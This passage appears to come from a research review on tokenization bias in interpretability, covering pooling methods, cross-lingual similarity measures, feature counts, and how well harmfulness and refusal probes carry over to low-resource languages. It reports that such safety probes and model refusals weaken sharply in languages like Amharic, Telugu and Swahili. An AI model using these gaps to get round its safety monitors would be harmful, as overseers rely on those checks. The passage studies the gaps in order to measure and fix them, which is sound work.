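One common probe design averages hidden states over all the tokens in a prompt and compares pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token. The earlier hidden states are identical and cancel out when one average is subtracted from the other, so the difference between the averages is exactly the difference between the last tokens' hidden states divided by the number of tokens. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirms this on more than 5,000 items. In a language that needs five times as many tokens, the difference between the averages would be one fifth as large,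 even if the last tokens' hidden states differed by the same amount.

#### Similarity between averages

Researchers also average hidden states to measure how similar two languages look inside a model. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that this measure rises with the number of tokens alone. All the hidden states in a layer tend to share a common component, and averaging removes much of what differs between them. For two unrelated texts of *m* and *n* tokens, the expected cosine similarity is about

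1 / √((1 + ρ/*m*)(1 + ρ/*n*))

where ρ compares the variation between tokens with the size of the common component. In their test with random vectors, ρ is about 41. Two texts of 20 tokens would then have an expected similarity of 0.33. If one of them took 100 tokens, it would be 0.48, although neither has any content.

Mitra and Kumar's formula implies that heavily fragmented text should look more similar to English than it is. This is the opposite of their argument that short tokenizations make English look like a privileged language. Their criticism also does not apply to the main result of Wendler and colleagues, who applied the lens to one token without averaging.

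The recommended alternative compares matching token positions, identified using tokens that occur in both texts. This works for English and French, which share many names and word pieces, but English and Khmer share little except numbers and punctuation.

#### Choosing a method

Averaging only the last fragment of each word would keep long words from dominating. *PoolBench* (2026) includes this method but finds words by looking for spaces, so its version would suit Hindi but not Thai or Khmer. The best choice also depends on the task. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), averaging gave 85% accuracy on a banking classification test with Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 34% for using only the last token. For predicting the next token, the last token was far better. The choice mattered most for short texts and much less at 64 or 128 tokens, so two methods could disagree on an English prompt but agree on its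 Khmer translation, which has more tokens.

Researchers should also read hidden states the same way when they train a probe and when they use it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that accuracy drops when a direction learned at the last token is applied to every token and the maximum score is used.

### Harmfulness probes by language

Studies of harmfulness probes usually report AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on English and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. They used the last token of the chat format.

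The easy test compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The hard test used XSTest, in which harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. For example, a question about killing a computer process might resemble one about killing a person.

| Language (script) | Easy, Qwen2.5 7B | Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | Hard, Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (Latin) | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French (Latin) | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
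| Spanish (Latin) | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese (Latin) | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin (Han) | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Arabic (Arabic) | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu (Telugu) | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili (Latin) | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic (Ethiopic) | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The easy test makes the probe look reliable everywhere, partly because its harmful and harmless prompts differ in length. Ranking English prompts by token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy test and 0.534 on the hard one.

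Fragmentation only partly explains the results on the hard test. Qwen's tokenizer uses 5.3 tokens per English word for Hindi and 5.2 for Amharic, but the probe works well in Hindi and is close to guessing in Amharic. It does as badly in Swahili as in Telugu, even though Swahili uses Latin letters. Across the nine languages, those with more tokens per English word tended to show a larger drop from the easy test to the hard one (the correlation was 0.59 for Qwen and 0.72 for Aya, and only Aya's was significant). When Balani and Panda controlled for translation quality and included both fragmentation and resource level in the analysis, neither was significant.

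Translation errors may account for some of the drop. But Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation scores, and the drop was sharp only in Telugu. The probe also used the layer that worked best in English. If rebuilding fragmented words takes extra layers, a later layer might work better for some languages.

In a study of 23 languages, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and tested it on the others, including Khmer, Burmese and Sinhala. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, yet the average refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. They conclude that models often represent harmfulness in low-resource languages but do not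 act on it.

Their harmless prompts were clearly harmless, so their results are more comparable to those from the easy test. Balani and Panda argue that a weak signal could pass such a test, and the drop in performance on their own hard test supports this.

Aziz and colleagues also found that scores were lower overall in low-resource languages, a shift that AUROC does not measure. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts score 8 and 2 in English but 4 and −2 in Khmer. The probe separates them perfectly in both languages, but an English threshold of 5 would miss every harmful Khmer prompt. The researchers set new thresholds using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, then strengthened the harmfulness direction whenever the probe detected a harmful prompt. Refusals of harmful prompts rose to 67.2% in the low-resource languages, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

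Their refusal rates don't follow fragmentation closely either. Without the intervention, Llama 3.1 8B refused 44.8% of harmful prompts in Khmer and 40.2% in Burmese, compared with 38.6% in Swahili and 20.8% in Yoruba, which both use Latin letters.

A third study found almost no shared signal. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal direction appears in the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in another language:

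retained share = (**r**ₑₙ · **r**ₗ) / (**r**ₑₙ · **r**ₑₙ) × 100%

Here **r**ₑₙ is the refusal direction computed from English prompts, and **r**ₗ is the one computed from prompts in the other language. For literal translations, the results at layer 16 were:

| Language (script) | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic (Ethiopic) | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa (Latin) | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
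| Swahili (Latin) | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi (Latin) | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Most of the Latin-script results are as weak as the Amharic ones, so an unfamiliar script cannot be the main cause. A negative share means harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, which is hard to reconcile with the high AUROC that Aziz and colleagues report for low-resource languages. The studies used different prompts, and Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction had the most effect. A result that depends so much on the prompts and layer is weak evidence about a language as a whole.

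Adding languages to a probe's training data may not be enough. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) compares an English-only harmfulness probe with one retrained on several languages, using prompts that mix languages. The retrained probe scored between 0.355 and 0.557, and in most cases it did no better than guessing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a smaller gap for Indian languages, with probe accuracy about seven points higher in English.

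### Counting features in windows of equal length

Some researchers count how often a feature is active in each language, to find out whether the languages share it. Harrasse and colleagues divided text into sequences of 16 tokens and counted a feature as active if it responded to at least one of them. For each feature, they calculated the share of active sequences that came from each language, *p*ₗ, and then the entropy of those shares:

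*H* = −Σₗ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ

After scaling, the score is 1 if all languages have equal shares and 0 if only one language activates the feature.

At a premium of 8, 16 tokens in the other language hold as much content as two English tokens. Suppose a concept comes up in both languages on average once per 100 English tokens' worth of content. A feature that responds to it would be active in about 15% of the English sequences (1 − 0.99¹⁶) but only 2% of the other language's sequences (1 − 0.99²). English sequences would make up 88% of the active ones, and the score would be 0.52 instead of 1. The feature would look mostly English only because each English sequence contains more content.

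Some features, such as one that responds to incomplete words, would instead be active more often in the fragmented language. The bias was probably modest in this study, because the tokenizer split Arabic only moderately more than English. It also doesn't easily explain the main pattern, in which the middle layers have the most shared features, because the windows were the same at every layer. The bias could be much larger for Khmer or Odia on a tokenizer that fragments them heavily. Counting over matching translations would give each language the same amount of content.

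### What a careful study would report

Three checks would make most of these results easier to interpret:

- **Token counts for each language.** Researchers should count tokens in their own prompts with the tokenizer of the model they study. For the logit lens, they should also report how many of the target words have a single token. For features, they should give the amount of content in each window.
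- **Results by word length in tokens.** If a probe does worse on longer-split words within Telugu, differences between languages can't be the reason. Rare words usually take more tokens, so the comparison should use words of similar frequency. Lens results should separate single-token words from those that begin with a fragment or a byte.
- **The same text split differently.** In English, this was enough to weaken the refusal probe of Wolf and colleagues. Some of the splits should have nearly the normal number of tokens, as in the test by Ghosh and Jyothi.

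For each language, probe studies should also report how many harmful prompts the probe misses and how many harmless ones it flags at the threshold it would have in practice. The harmless prompts should include some that resemble harmful ones, and a fluent speaker should check that the translations preserve the difference.
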